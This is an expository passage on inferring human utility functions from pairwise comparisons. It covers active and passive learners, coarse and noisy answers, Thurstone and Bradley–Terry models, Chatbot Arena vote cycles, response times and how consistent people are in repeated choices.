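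Monotonicity helps so little because it doesn't constrain trade-offs between features. With ten features, 252 outcomes have five good features and five bad ones. None of these outcomes is at least as good as another on every feature, so a monotone function can assign 0 or 1 to each independently. With twenty features, 184,756 outcomes have ten good features and ten bad ones, and the same holds for them.

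### How a comparison cuts the space of weights

The usual solution is to assume that utility is a weighted sum of the features:

u(x) = w1·x1 + w2·x2 + … + wd·xd,

where no weight is negative and the weights add up to 1. The outcome that is worst on every feature then has a utility of 0, and the one that is best on every feature has 1. The assumption is strong. It implies, for example, that extra space is worth as much in a flat far from the station as in one next door. But the learner now has only d − 1 numbers to find, because the last weight follows from the others.

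Suppose a tenant cares about rent, the walk and size, with weights w1, w2 and w3. Two flats are equally large. The first scores 0.2 higher on rent and 0.4 lower on the walk, so the tenant prefers the first flat if w1 is more than twice w2 (0.2·w1 > 0.4·w2). If the tenant chooses the second flat, the learner can rule out every set of weights in which w1 is more than twice w2.

The possible sets of three weights form a triangle, where each corner represents a tenant who cares about only one feature. The comparison divides the triangle with a straight line, and the answer shows which side the tenant's weights are on. Each further question cuts the remaining region again. With more features, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape and the line becomes a flat surface, but each question still divides the region in the same way. The direction of the cut depends only on the differences between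 the two options' features.

### Pairs the learner receives and pairs it chooses

Ge and colleagues distinguish predicting a person's answers to new comparisons from recovering the weights. They also distinguish a *passive* learner, which receives its pairs, from an *active* learner, which chooses them.

If the human is precise, a passive learner can mispredict at most a fraction ε of new pairs from the same source after a number of answers proportional to d/ε, where d is the number of features, plus a term for confidence. For 20 features, ε = 0.01 and 95% confidence, that is about 2,300 answers, ignoring constant factors.

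The same learner may never find the weights. Suppose that in every pair it receives, one flat is cheaper, larger and closer to the station than the other. Every tenant picks that flat, whether they care only about rent or only about size. The learner predicts these answers perfectly but learns nothing about how a tenant would trade rent against size.

As noted earlier, prediction under random errors can require exponentially many answers. This happens when the source supplies the same pair every time and the two options are so close in value that the human picks the better one with probability at most 1/2 + e^(−1/ε). For ε = 0.1, this bound is only 0.000045 above one half, and the learner needs at least on the order of 22,000 answers. For ε = 0.01, the learner needs more than 10^43.

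The learner fails only on options that hardly differ, which makes this bound less worrying. With a logistic noise scale of s = 0.05, an advantage of 0.000045 corresponds to a utility difference of about 0.00001, so a wrong prediction loses almost no utility. Ge and colleagues also show that the number of answers grows only as a power of 1/ε if the source spreads its pairs out enough that few are close to a tie. The usual logistic and bell-shaped noise models both allow this.

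Random mistakes in the answers can help a passive learner find the weights if the form of the mistakes is known, because the mistake rate depends on how much the two outcomes differ in utility. If the mistakes are logistic and the pairs vary in every direction, the error in the estimated weights shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), where d is the number of features and n is the number of answers.

An active learner with a precise human can find the weights quickly by using bisection in each of d − 1 directions. For each cut, it has to construct a pair of options that splits the remaining region roughly in half in that direction. At the end, the true weights lie in a small box, and the learner takes the centre of the box as its estimate. Here ε is the distance between the true and the estimated weights, which is the square root of the sum of the squared errors. Each side of the box must be 2ε/√(d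 − 1) long to keep this distance within ε, so the number of questions is of the order of

(d − 1) · log2(√(d − 1)/(2ε)).

For 20 features and ε = 0.01, this is 19 · log2(√19/0.02) ≈ 148 questions with constants left out, or about 25 minutes of answering. Forty features take about 320 questions. Making the weights for 20 features ten times as accurate takes about 63 more questions.

An error of 0.01 in the weights can make the utility of a flat wrong by as much as 0.022, because small errors in the 20 weights can add up. Reducing the maximum error in utility to 0.01 takes about 170 questions.

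No method can do much better. The learner has to distinguish on the order of (1/ε)^(d−1) sets of weights, and Zilberstein and colleagues use the same kind of counting as for a single outcome to show that this takes at least on the order of d · log(1/ε) comparisons. If the utility function is only smooth, the learner has to find a similarly large number of values one by one, whereas if it is linear, each answer narrows down the weights, which determine the value of every outcome.

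The active method assumes that the learner can find or invent an option with any combination of features. It is easy to describe an imaginary flat with the required features, but harder to write a paragraph whose features in a language model's representation have exactly the required values. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the method may require practical tricks.

The method also needs many answers when the human makes random errors. The learner repeats each question many times and uses the majority answer. If there is no clear majority, it concludes that the weights are close to the dividing surface and moves on to the next direction. For 20 features, ε = 0.01, a logistic noise scale of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the formula in the proof gives about 240,000 repeats per cut, or about 36 million answers in total. The method is "efficient" in the technical sense that this total grows only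 as a power of d and 1/ε. A less cautious method would need far fewer answers, but the proof does not establish how many.

### What a coarse answer leaves unresolved

If the human has a resolution of δ, each comparison divides the space of weights with a band instead of a line. In the example above, the difference between the two flats' utilities was 0.2·w1 − 0.4·w2. With δ = 0.05, a tenant who must choose and picks the second flat has shown only that this difference is at most 0.05, so w1 is at most 2·w2 + 0.25. The band contains all weights that make the difference between −0.05 and 0.05, inclusive, and these are compatible with both answers.

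The learner can make the band thinner by making the two flats differ more. If the first flat is better by 0.5 on rent and worse by 1 on the walk, the dividing line is the same, but the answer now shows that w1 is at most 2·w2 + 0.1. The learner can't increase the differences further, because a difference of 1 on the walk is already the whole range of that feature.

With two features, rent has weight w and the walk has weight 1 − w. The strongest contrast is between a flat with the best rent and the worst walk, and one with the worst rent and the best walk. Their utilities differ by 2w − 1, so with δ = 0.05 the tenant may give either answer when w is between 0.475 and 0.525, and the estimated weight can be wrong by 0.025, or δ/2. This error floor is lower than the floor of δ for a single outcome compared with lotteries, because a change in w raises one flat's utility and lowers the other's.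 The improvement is smaller when the weights are very unequal. At w = 0.1, the learner has to balance the full range of rent against only a ninth of the range of the walk, and the tenant may give either answer for weights within 0.045 of w.

With many features, the same δ can leave a larger share of each weight undetermined. Suppose two tenants judge flats on 20 features and agree on 18 of the weights. The first gives parking a weight of 0.05, and the second gives it 0 and adds the 0.05 to size. Both could answer every question as though parking had a weight of 0.025 and the other 0.025 went to size. Compared with this compromise, each tenant's own weights change the difference between two flats by at most 0.025 for parking and 0.025 for size, or 0.05 in total. δ allows mistakes of that size, so no comparison can separate the tenants. With 20 features, the average weight is 0.05, so the learner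 cannot tell a feature of average importance from one that doesn't matter.

This describes the arbitrary-answer model. If the human instead reports ties, the learner can look for both edges of each band, as it would for a single outcome. If the errors are random and independent, the learner can average them out.

Zilberstein and colleagues build the thick band into their method by keeping all weights that fit every answer to within δ. In the first phase, the learner repeatedly cuts the remaining region near its centre, along the direction in which the weights are most uncertain. The second phase starts from a long list of outcomes. The learner asks the person to rank a small sample, then uses the ranking to remove every other outcome that cannot be the best. Errors from coarse answers can add up in these deductions. If a deduction combines answers whose multipliers add up to B, the utility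 could be wrong by as much as Bδ, so the learner should avoid deductions with a large B.

In simulations with six features and a target distance of 0.05, each comparison had a random error of up to δ. The feature-by-feature bisection of Ge and colleagues lost the most accuracy, and the two-phase method had about 30% less error. For δ = 0.1, Zilberstein and colleagues report only that the two-phase method's error stayed below 0.35, so it could have been up to seven times the target.

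Human participants also tested the method by comparing pairs of results for the United States heart transplant system. The results had six features, including the years of life gained per donor heart, survival on the waiting list and the distance the hearts travel. Participants could answer "too close to call". The 26 who finished answered 40 questions on average, ranging from 17 to 74. Those who gave up stopped after about eight, and the study excluded them. The participants came from academic communities, so the resulting weights do not represent patients or surgeons.

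Each person then answered ten more random questions to test the learned weights. The weights predicted 80% of choices, excluding answers of "too close to call". The figure rose to 93.6% when predictions also counted as correct if the learned utilities were within 0.1 of agreeing with the choice. Since this looser criterion counts any wrong prediction about a close pair as correct, the higher figure mainly shows that large contradictions were rare.

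The test cannot show how many of the remaining mistakes come from the person and how many come from assuming a weighted sum. To check that assumption, Zilberstein and colleagues gave language models the participants' answers and written explanations and asked them to predict the same choices. For the 13 people who had written explanations, the weighted sum was right 82.3% of the time and the best language model setup was right 79.2% of the time. This is weak evidence for the weighted sum, because the 13 people answered only 130 test questions in total.

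### Comparing whole policies

In the transplant study, people compared the results of a whole system instead of deciding which patient should get a heart. A rule for making such decisions is called a *policy*. In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) ask how many comparisons of policies a learner needs to find the best one for a particular user. One of their examples is navigation, where users differ in how much they care about travel time, traffic and scenery. The learner already knows how each policy performs on each of k objectives, but not how much weight the user gives each objective.

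Comparing single journeys could mislead the learner, as comparing single runs did with the robot controllers. To keep the comparison fair and readable, Shao and colleagues show each policy as at most k + 1 example journeys, each with a probability, chosen so that their weighted averages match the policy's true performance exactly. A random sample might miss rare events such as crashes, which could be all a cautious user cares about.

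Their user follows the reported-tie model, with "indistinguishable" as the answer for a tie. (Shao and colleagues write ε for the resolution δ.) The learner proceeds as follows:

1. For each objective, compute the policy that does best on it. Ask the user to compare these policies, and keep the winner as a benchmark.
2. Choose further policies that differ from the benchmark, and from one another, as much as possible. This step needs no questions.
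3. Compare each of these policies with a mixture that follows the benchmark with some probability and otherwise does nothing, which has a value of 0. Adjust the probability by bisection until the user answers "indistinguishable". If the policy is worth more than the benchmark, dilute the policy instead.
4. Use the resulting ratios to solve for the weights, and compute the best policy for them.

The third step is a standard gamble with the benchmark and "do nothing" as anchors. Each ratio takes a logarithmic number of questions, so the total is on the order of k · log(k/δ). This growth is called *quasilinear* because it is only slightly faster than linear growth in k. For 20 objectives and δ = 0.05, the total is about 170 questions, ignoring constants.

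The size of the differences between policies matters because the user can report ties. Suppose a second route is just like the benchmark but slightly more scenic, and the user calls the two indistinguishable. The learner would set their values equal and give scenery zero weight, however much the user likes it. Choosing very different policies in the second step makes this mistake less likely.

Even so, the guarantee is weak. The value lost by following the learner's final policy instead of the user's true best one is at most of the order of k^(13/6) · δ^(1/3). Because of the cube root, halving this bound takes a resolution eight times as fine. With two objectives, a scale from 0 to 1 and a constant factor of 1, the bound is informative only if δ is below about 0.011. Shao and colleagues leave open whether a better dependence on δ is possible.

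The error arises partly because the search stops at the first tie, which may be anywhere in the band. If the band's edges are sharp, finding both of them, as for a single outcome, would give the ratio much more accurately. Shao and colleagues suggest measuring δ by comparing the benchmark with a slightly diluted version of itself, but they use the result only to set a parameter of their algorithm.

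### Many people, one or two questions each

A developer may have thousands of people who will each answer only one question. One answer is far too little to learn a person's weights, but the answers together can be enough to learn the average weights. In *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026) represent each person by a set of weights, which can be negative, and scale every set to the same length. This scaling determines how much each person counts in the average, which preferences alone cannot settle. The learner asks each person to make one comparison, chosen at random so that the difference between the two options' features is equally likely to point in any direction.

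To estimate the average, the learner adds up this difference over all the questions where the person prefers the first option, then rescales the total. A single answer gives little information about a person, but it slightly favours the directions that the person likes. Over many random questions, everything else cancels out. To estimate the average weights to within an error of ε, the learner needs a number of people proportional to d/ε², plus an allowance for confidence. For 20 features, ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, it needs about 6,000 people, leaving out constants. Because utilities are linear, the average weights are all the learner needs to find the option with the highest average utility.

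Asking each person only one question cannot show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a town wants more parking and the other half wants less, with equal strength. Every question about parking splits the town evenly, and so does every question about anything else. A second town, divided in the same way over street trees, would give the same answers. Yet a new car park would please half of the first town and anger the other half, while the second town would not care.

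Asking each person two questions solves this problem, because the learner can see which answers go together. In the first town, people who prefer one plan with more parking also tend to prefer another. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves that if each person answers two questions, the answers determine the whole distribution of weights. The number of people needed to measure how widely opinions spread still grows roughly as d/ε². Finer details require many more people. For the third moment, which describes how lopsided the distribution is, the bound with two questions per person exceeds 10^14 people when there are 20 features.

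A single graded question also works in principle. If people say whether they *strongly* prefer the first option, meaning that its utility exceeds the other's by more than some threshold, their answers determine the whole distribution for almost every threshold. Ge and colleagues do not say how many people this method needs, because the calculation becomes unstable near certain thresholds.

These results assume that respondents can see any difference in utility, however small, or, in an extension, that they err at random in a known way. With 20 features and δ = 0.05 on this scale, about 17% of random questions would involve a difference too small to see. If people answer these questions at random, their answers cancel out, and the estimated average points in the right direction and is only about 2% too short. A shared bias is more harmful. If everyone picks the cheaper option when in doubt,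 the learner will overestimate how much people care about price, and asking more people will not correct the error.

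## When do inconsistent answers reveal how strong a preference is?

A person who sometimes contradicts himself can reveal more about the strength of his preferences than one who never does. Suppose three flats have utilities of 0.50, 0.54 and 0.65. A perfectly precise tenant always prefers the second flat to the first and the third to the second, and would give the same answers if the utilities were 0.50, 0.51 and 0.99. A tenant who errs at random, following the logistic formula with a noise scale of s = 0.05, picks the second flat over the first about 69% of the time and the third over the second about 90% of the time. Because the rate rises with the difference in utility, the learner can measure these differences without offering lotteries.

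As with a single outcome, the learner inverts the logistic formula to turn a choice rate P into a difference in utility:

(u(a) − u(b))/s = ln(P/(1 − P)).

The fraction P/(1 − P) is the *odds* of choosing a. Its logarithm, the *log-odds*, is the utility difference in units of the noise scale. The last column of the table shows what the learner would infer if the noise were bell-shaped instead, with the two curves matched at 75%.

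| Share of answers for the better option | Odds | Difference in noise scales | Difference in utility if s = 0.05 | Difference with bell-shaped noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 3 to 2 | 0.41 | 0.020 | 0.41 |
| 75% | 3 to 1 | 1.10 | 0.055 | 1.10 |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 4.60 | 0.230 | 3.79 |
| 99.9% | 999 to 1 | 6.91 | 0.345 | 5.03 |

When a person chooses the preferred option up to 75% of the time, the two curves give nearly the same difference in utility. At 99.9%, the bell-shaped curve gives a difference 27% smaller, so estimates of large differences depend heavily on the assumed curve.

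The learner can partly check the formula, because differences in utility add up. The tenant's rates of 69% and 90% correspond to 0.8 and 2.2 noise scales, so the third flat should be 3.0 noise scales above the first, and the tenant should choose it over the first about 95% of the time. If the tenant does so only 80% of the time, no utilities fit all three rates under the formula.

### From noticeable steps to choice rates

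The idea began with the measurement of sensations. Fechner's *Elements of Psychophysics* (1860) treated the strength of a sensation as the sum of many small increments. Under Weber's law, equal percentage increases in a stimulus feel equally large, so going from 10 units to 11 adds as much sensation as going from 100 to 110. The total sensation therefore grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

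The traditional account of this theory counts just noticeable steps. If a weight must be 10% heavier before a person notices, seven steps fit between 100 and 200 grams, and another seven between 200 and 400 grams, so the two differences should feel equally large. The count is crude because the seventh step reaches only 195 grams, which leaves the last 5 grams uncounted. Dzhafarov and Colonius point out in *The Fechnerian Idea* (2011) that Fechner derived his law without counting steps and regarded the count as an approximation. He also had a finer measure of sensitivity, based on how quickly the share of correct judgements rises as the difference between the two weights grows.

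To count steps in utility, a learner would need a chain of options, each just noticeably better than the last. It would also have to assume that every noticeable step adds the same utility.

In 1927, Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, based the whole scale on inconsistency. He argued that a just noticeable difference exists only because people judge the same pair differently on different occasions. As in the random-answer model, the apparent quality of a specimen of handwriting varies around a typical value from one look to the next. If S1 and S2 are the typical values, σ1 and σ2 the standard deviations of the fluctuations, and r the correlation between them, then

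S1 − S2 = x · √(σ1² + σ2² − 2r·σ1·σ2),

where x is the observed choice rate converted into standard deviations of a bell curve. Even if r is the same for every pair, each specimen has both a value and a spread to estimate. A set of five is the smallest for which the rates outnumber the unknowns, with ten rates for nine unknowns. Thurstone's simplest version assumes equal, uncorrelated spreads, which gives S1 − S2 = 1.414 · σ · x. A rate of 75% then means a difference of 0.95σ.

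This method needs no physical scale, so it works for handwriting or political opinions as well as for weights. But Thurstone defined his scale as the spacing that makes the fluctuations bell-shaped. A learner whose utilities must also predict choices between lotteries can't choose the spacing that way, because those choices already fix it. Suppose that, on the scale fixed by lotteries, a person's noise is 0.05 near the bottom and 0.02 near the top. If a pair near the bottom and a pair near the top have the same choice rate, the utility difference is 2.5 times as large in the bottom pair. Choice rates give the right distances for decisions under risk only if the noise is constant on the lottery scale.

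In 1952, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the version that most developers of reward models now use. It gives each option a positive strength, and the odds of choosing one option over another are the ratio of their strengths. If A beats B at odds of 3 to 1 and B beats C at 2 to 1, then A beats C at 6 to 1. An option's utility in the logistic formula is s times the logarithm of its strength.

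### What unlimited answers can fix

Some features of a utility function stay undetermined no matter how many answers the learner collects. The table lists the features that can change without affecting any answer.

| Kind of answer | Changes that no answer can reveal |
|---|---|
| Perfect comparisons of sure outcomes | Anything that keeps the order |
| Logistic comparisons, s known | Adding a constant |
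| Logistic comparisons, s unknown | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |
| Perfect comparisons of lotteries | Adding a constant, or multiplying by a positive number |

Setting the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 removes the remaining freedom in every row except the top one.

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves similar results for sequences of actions. Each step has a reward, and the human compares the total rewards of two sequences. If the human can compare fragments of any length and errs according to the logistic formula with a known s, the answers determine the reward of every possible step. They also determine the zero point, because the human can compare a single step with an empty sequence.

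Comparing only complete sequences leaves the rewards less determined. Suppose we change a delivery robot's rewards by adding 5 points for entering a lift and subtracting 5 for leaving it. If later rewards aren't discounted, every journey that begins and ends outside the lift keeps the same total, so comparisons of such journeys cannot reveal the change. Perfect comparisons of lotteries over complete sequences cannot reveal it either, nor can they reveal whether all rewards have been multiplied by a positive number.

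Perfect comparisons of fragments reveal more about the rewards in some environments than in others. In some, the answers determine the rewards up to a positive multiple. In others, they determine only the order of the rewards and which are positive, negative or zero. Fragments can reveal more than order because, like bundles, they let the human compare sums.

Noisy comparisons can thus be less ambiguous than perfect ones, but Skalse and colleagues stress that this depends on the precise form of the noise and on having unlimited data. If a human erred 10% of the time no matter how much two options differed in utility, their answers would reveal only how they rank the options.

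The size of the noise also matters when no convention fixes the unit. In *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2026) estimate how probable an expert thinks different values are by having the expert repeatedly pick the more probable of two. They treat the logarithm of probability as the utility. If the true noise scale is 0.5 but the learner assumes 1, the learner doubles every difference between logarithms, so a value that the expert considers twice as probable as another is estimated to be four times as probable.

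Estimating a choice rate also requires repeated answers to the same comparison, but large data sets for training AI systems typically contain each comparison only once (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025, *ResponseRank*). The learner must then treat answers about similar pairs as repeats, so its estimates of preference strength depend on how well it recognises similar pairs.

### When one option almost always wins

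A rate close to 100% shows that a difference is large, but hardly how large. Thurstone already warned that observed rates of 99% and 55% are not equally reliable. With m independent answers, the standard error of the estimated difference, in noise scales, is approximately

1/√(m · P(1 − P)).

Estimating the utility difference between two options with a standard error of half a noise scale takes 17 answers when the person picks the better option 60% of the time, 21 at 75% and 404 at 99%. On average, only four of those 404 answers favour the worse option, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how many do.

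For larger differences, the number of answers needed grows exponentially, by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra noise scale. With s = 0.05, outcomes worth 0.2 and 0.7 are ten noise scales apart. The human picks the worse one about once in 22,000 questions, and the learner needs about 88,000 answers to measure the difference to within half a noise scale. For a difference of 20 noise scales, it needs about 1.9 billion. A learner that must accept whatever pairs it receives may get only pairs with large differences, so guarantees for such learners can contain a factor that grows exponentially with the range of utilities.

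A learner that chooses its pairs can avoid this by using intermediate options. If it finds four outcomes that divide a difference of ten noise scales into five equal steps, it can measure each step separately and add the results. Each step is two noise scales, which gives a choice rate of 88%, and reaching the same standard error takes about 950 answers in total. A difference of 20 noise scales, divided into ten such steps, takes about 3,800 answers. With steps of this size, the number of answers grows with the square of the difference instead of exponentially.

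The assumed curve also matters less when the steps are small. With bell-shaped noise matched at 75%, a rate of 88% corresponds to 1.92 noise scales instead of 2, only 4% less. But the learner must find suitable intermediate options, and any bias that favours the better option at every step adds up along the chain.

This matters when the learner has to weigh a large loss against a small gain, as in most decisions under risk. A learner that only has to identify the better of the two outcomes doesn't need any of this, since a few answers are enough.

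### Learning without knowing the curve

The learner can still measure differences in utility without knowing the form of the noise, as long as the same curve relates those differences to choice rates for every pair. Suppose a tenant picks a flat 16 minutes from the station over one 20 minutes away 70% of the time, and also picks a flat 12 minutes away over the 16-minute one 70% of the time. If choice rates rise with the difference in utility, the two differences must be equal, so the middle flat's utility is exactly halfway between the others, whether the noise is logistic, bell-shaped or something else. If the second rate were 85%, the second difference would be larger, but the learner could not tell by how much from these rates alone.

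With enough options, such comparisons of differences determine the utility function except for its zero point and unit. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by Patrick Suppes and Muriel Winet that gives conditions for this. With few options, the learner gets only a range for each utility.

It is also possible to improve an AI system without measuring distances at all. The method in *Sign-SZPO* adjusts a policy using only the direction of people's preferences:

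1. Change the policy's parameters slightly in a random direction.
2. Run the old and new policies, and ask which of two batches of runs is better on average. Repeat this with fresh batches.
3. If most answers favour the new policy, move the parameters in that direction. Otherwise, move them the opposite way.

The proof requires only that the unknown curve is smooth and symmetric, rises with the difference, and has a positive slope at the tie. The two policies differ only slightly, so the comparisons don't fall on the flat ends of the curve. The bound on the method's error grows as a power of the range of total rewards rather than exponentially.

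The method has other limitations. The part of the bound that comes from majority votes shrinks as N^(−1/4), where N is the number of comparisons per adjustment, so halving it takes 16 times as many comparisons. The method is also only guaranteed to find a policy that small changes barely improve, and a much better policy may exist. Finally, the learner ends up with a policy, not a utility function that it could use for other decisions.

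### When the noise varies from pair to pair

If some options are harder to judge than others, knowing that the curve rises is not enough to compare the strengths of two preferences. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example in which judges compare three specimens of handwriting, A, B and C. The standard deviation of their opinions is 1.5 times as large for B as for A, and 1.5 times as large for C as for B. B is better than A by one standard deviation of the opinions about A, and C is better than B by one standard deviation of the opinions about B. The second difference is therefore 1.5 times the first, but in both cases 71% of judgements favour the better specimen. A learner that takes equal rates to mean equal differences would wrongly put B exactly halfway between A and C.

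Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, studies a similar problem in which people's attention varies. The model is

log-odds = η + β · Δ,

where Δ is the difference in value that careful thought would reveal and β measures how much attention the person gives it. The term η is a pull towards one option for reasons unrelated to value, such as its position or a familiar format. An even split may mean that two answers are equally good, or that one contains a serious but subtle error that people rarely notice.

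In one of Xing's examples, careful thought puts A one unit above B, and B one unit above C. People pick A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time. This could happen if C is obviously worse than B but A's advantages are hard to spot. The log-odds are 0.4, 0.4 and 2.0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, A's log-odds against C should be the sum of the two steps, 2.4, so people should pick A over C 92% of the time. They do so only 60% of the time, so no set of scores fits all three rates. With equal numbers of answers for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.12 noise scales above A, even though the majority is right about every pair. Ranking the options by how many majorities they win would have given the correct order.

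More answers do not solve the problem, because some combination of attention and pulls can make any utilities reproduce the observed rates exactly. Even without pulls, any utilities that agree with the majorities fit, because attention can differ from pair to pair in whatever way explains the differences between the rates.

Varying attention also undermines the advice to ask questions whose answers split evenly, because that advice assumes the noise is known and constant. If the split is even because people are not noticing what matters, the answers are random and the learner gains no information from them. When attention is low but not zero, halving it has the same effect as halving the difference in utility between the options, so the learner needs about four times as many answers to find out which option is better.

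### Evidence from votes on language models

Xing looks for signs of this problem in votes from Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare the answers of two language models. The data contain 57,477 votes on 64 models. Xing removes ties and pairs with fewer than 100 decisive votes, then keeps the largest connected group of models, which leaves 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of 32 models.

If one score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around every cycle would add up to zero, apart from sampling error. With three models, for example, these are the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A. Xing finds that 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds fails to cancel. In votes simulated from the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model, this share averages 2.5%, exceeds 3.5% in one simulation in twenty, and reaches 4.2% or more in about 0.8% of simulations.

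The discrepancy is statistically clear but small. Using one score per model loses about 0.0034 bits of information per vote, part of which is sampling noise. The result depends on how the analysis treats ties, which made up 31% of votes. If each tie counts as half a win for each model, the probability of a discrepancy at least this large arising by chance rises to about 6%.

Limited attention is only one possible cause of cycles. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and one model may be better at code while another is better at poetry. Combining such votes can produce cycles even if every voter pays full attention to every answer.

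### Differences between people

A second data set shows more directly that the noise varies from person to person. Twenty-five people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the angles, so they knew how much closer one bar was than the other, from zero to three levels. Xing fits a logistic curve to each person's choices, and the steepest curve is six times as steep as the flattest. At a difference of one level, the person with the steepest curve would choose correctly about 94% of the time, and the person with the flattest about 61%.

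Pooling answers from such people distorts the estimated distances between options. Suppose a learner combines equal numbers of answers from the most and least sensitive participants without knowing who gave which. The average rate of correct answers is 77% when the options differ by one level and 90% when they differ by three. A single logistic curve converts these rates to 1.23 and 2.16 noise scales, so a difference three times as large looks only 1.8 times as large. This happens because the more sensitive participant is already almost always right, so further increases in the pooled rate have to come from the less sensitive one.

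For the same difference in angle, one extra second of looking at a bar also went with an increase of 0.91 in the log-odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a full level of quality. Looking longer may have influenced the choice, but people may also look longer at an option they are already about to choose.

### What response times add

The response time for a single answer can reveal the size of a difference. In the experiment with the bars, people took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally good and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better but only 0.0001 bits about the size of the difference. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size, which is still little but about 350 times as much as the choice.

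Xing suggests using response times to distinguish near-ties from large differences that people fail to notice. The experiment did not test this directly, because both bars were in plain view. Someone who overlooks an error in a long answer might decide quickly, or might take as long as they would with a real tie.

Response times also vary for reasons unrelated to preference, since some people read faster and some texts are longer. The method in *ResponseRank* therefore compares times only within groups, such as one person's answers. It ranks the comparisons in each group from fastest to slowest, assuming that faster answers reflect larger differences in utility, and then fits utilities that make this ranking probable. The model fills the ranking from the top, drawing each entry from those that remain with probability proportional to e^d, where d is the chosen option's utility minus the other's.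 The method also places a dummy entry with d = 0 last, which favours utilities that are higher for the chosen option. If a group contains only one comparison, the method reduces to Bradley–Terry.

Suppose a person answers one question in 1.2 seconds and another in 2.3 seconds. If the learner assigns differences of 1.7 and 0.5 noise scales to these answers, the probability of the ranking is 42%. Swapping the two differences lowers it to 17%. Bradley–Terry gives the pair of choices the same probability under either assignment.

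In simulations with artificial response times, the method needed only 61% to 83% as much data as Bradley–Terry to reach the same accuracy. Kaufmann and colleagues tested the method with real response times from MultiPref, a data set in which 227 crowdworkers compared texts, with four judgements available for each pair. These response times did not help, perhaps because the workers also had to rate several qualities and justify their choices, which took extra time.

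Agreement among the four judgements was a better sign of strength than asking people whether their preference was slight or clear. Using agreement raised the score on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, and matched Bradley–Terry's final score with about 30% fewer pairs. Using people's stated strength raised the score by only 0.6 points, which could be chance. On held-out MultiPref comparisons, even random rankings beat the main Bradley–Terry model, so some of the improvement there came from the training method itself. Random rankings did not help on RewardBench 2.

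Measuring agreement requires several answers per pair, so a data set with 30% fewer pairs may not need fewer answers than one with a single judgement per pair. Agreement is also a choice rate, but measured across people instead of across repeated answers from one person. Thurstone allowed this substitution but warned against it when prejudices split the group. If four people split evenly between two texts, all four may have almost no preference, or each side may feel strongly that the other is wrong.

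## How coarse are human comparisons in practice?

People often change their answer when asked to choose between the same two gambles again. Chen and Liu take their figure of 75% to 85% consistency from Hey's *Does Repetition Improve Consistency?* (2001), in which people answered the same questions five times in random order. But Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, give Hey's average as 89.8%, above that range. Spicer and colleagues' own measurements of 80.7% and 76.0% fall within the range, as does the 79% they quote from a 2012 study by Glöckner and Pachur.

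The 80.7% figure comes from an experiment in which 155 people chose between gambles with outcomes from a £1 loss to a £5 gain. They saw each pair of gambles four times, and at the end a computer played out one of their chosen gambles for real money. Spicer and colleagues compared every pair of answers a person gave to the same question and calculated the share that matched. Random choices would match 50% of the time. The 76.0% figure comes from 28 people who answered a different set of questions twelve times, spread over three days in one week. Both figures exclude participants who often failed to pick an obviously better gamble, so they describe people who were paying attention.

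Spicer and colleagues found that answers matched less often the further apart the rounds were. Asking the questions in the same order each time made no difference. Hey compared only answers from neighbouring rounds, which may be why his figure is higher.

Participants also became more consistent with practice, but their choices did not get closer to maximising expected value. In the first experiment they moved away from it, and increasingly picked the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. A learner that measured only consistency would treat this partial switch to a simpler rule as a drop in noise. Hey found that noise faded with practice for some people but stayed high for others.

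### What a consistency rate measures

A consistency rate understates how reliable a single answer is, because two answers can differ if either of them is a slip. If a person picks their usual favourite with probability P, and the answers are independent, two answers match with probability

P² + (1 − P)².

A rate of 80.7% then gives P = 0.89, so about one answer in nine goes against the person's usual preference. This assumes all the questions are equally hard. But a person who is certain about 61% of the questions and answers the other 39% at random would also match 80.7% of the time, so the average rate fits steady noise and a sharp threshold equally well.

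In *Stochastic Choice and Preferences*, 90% of participants chose different lotteries across three repetitions. This is compatible with the much higher rates above, because one changed choice is enough to count a participant as inconsistent.

### Robots that walk almost alike

Unlike studies of repeated choice, the human test in *DAPPER* shows whether people declare a tie when they can. Five participants each answered the same 105 questions about a four-legged robot. One video showed how the robot should walk, and the participants said which of two other videos came closer to it, or answered "Can't decide". The robot's body height and tilt differed between videos. Because the target was known, the researchers could mark each answer right or wrong.

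In this test, the distinctness of two videos was the difference between the two robots' errors, meaning their distances from the target. A robot's error was its height error as a share of the height range plus its tilt error as a share of the tilt range, with the sum divided by √2. The largest difference between two robots' errors was about 0.57.

For the pairs that differed least, people answered "Can't decide" about 60% of the time. That share fell as the difference grew, and above 0.4 all five participants could always decide. When they decided, they were right more than 80% of the time at every level of difference, and above 0.3 they were always right.

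A difference of 0.4 is large, roughly that between a robot exactly on target and one that is 16 cm too low and tilted by 4 degrees. Anybody could see that difference in a direct comparison, so eyesight probably explains only part of the result. Participants also had to weigh height against tilt and were free to decide which mattered more, whereas the scoring gave both equal weight. Suppose one robot is at the right height but tilted by 8 degrees, and the other is level but 8 cm too low. Under the scoring, the second is closer to the target. A participant who saw both clearly but cared mainly about height would pick the first and be marked wrong.

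### The same person judging the same texts twice

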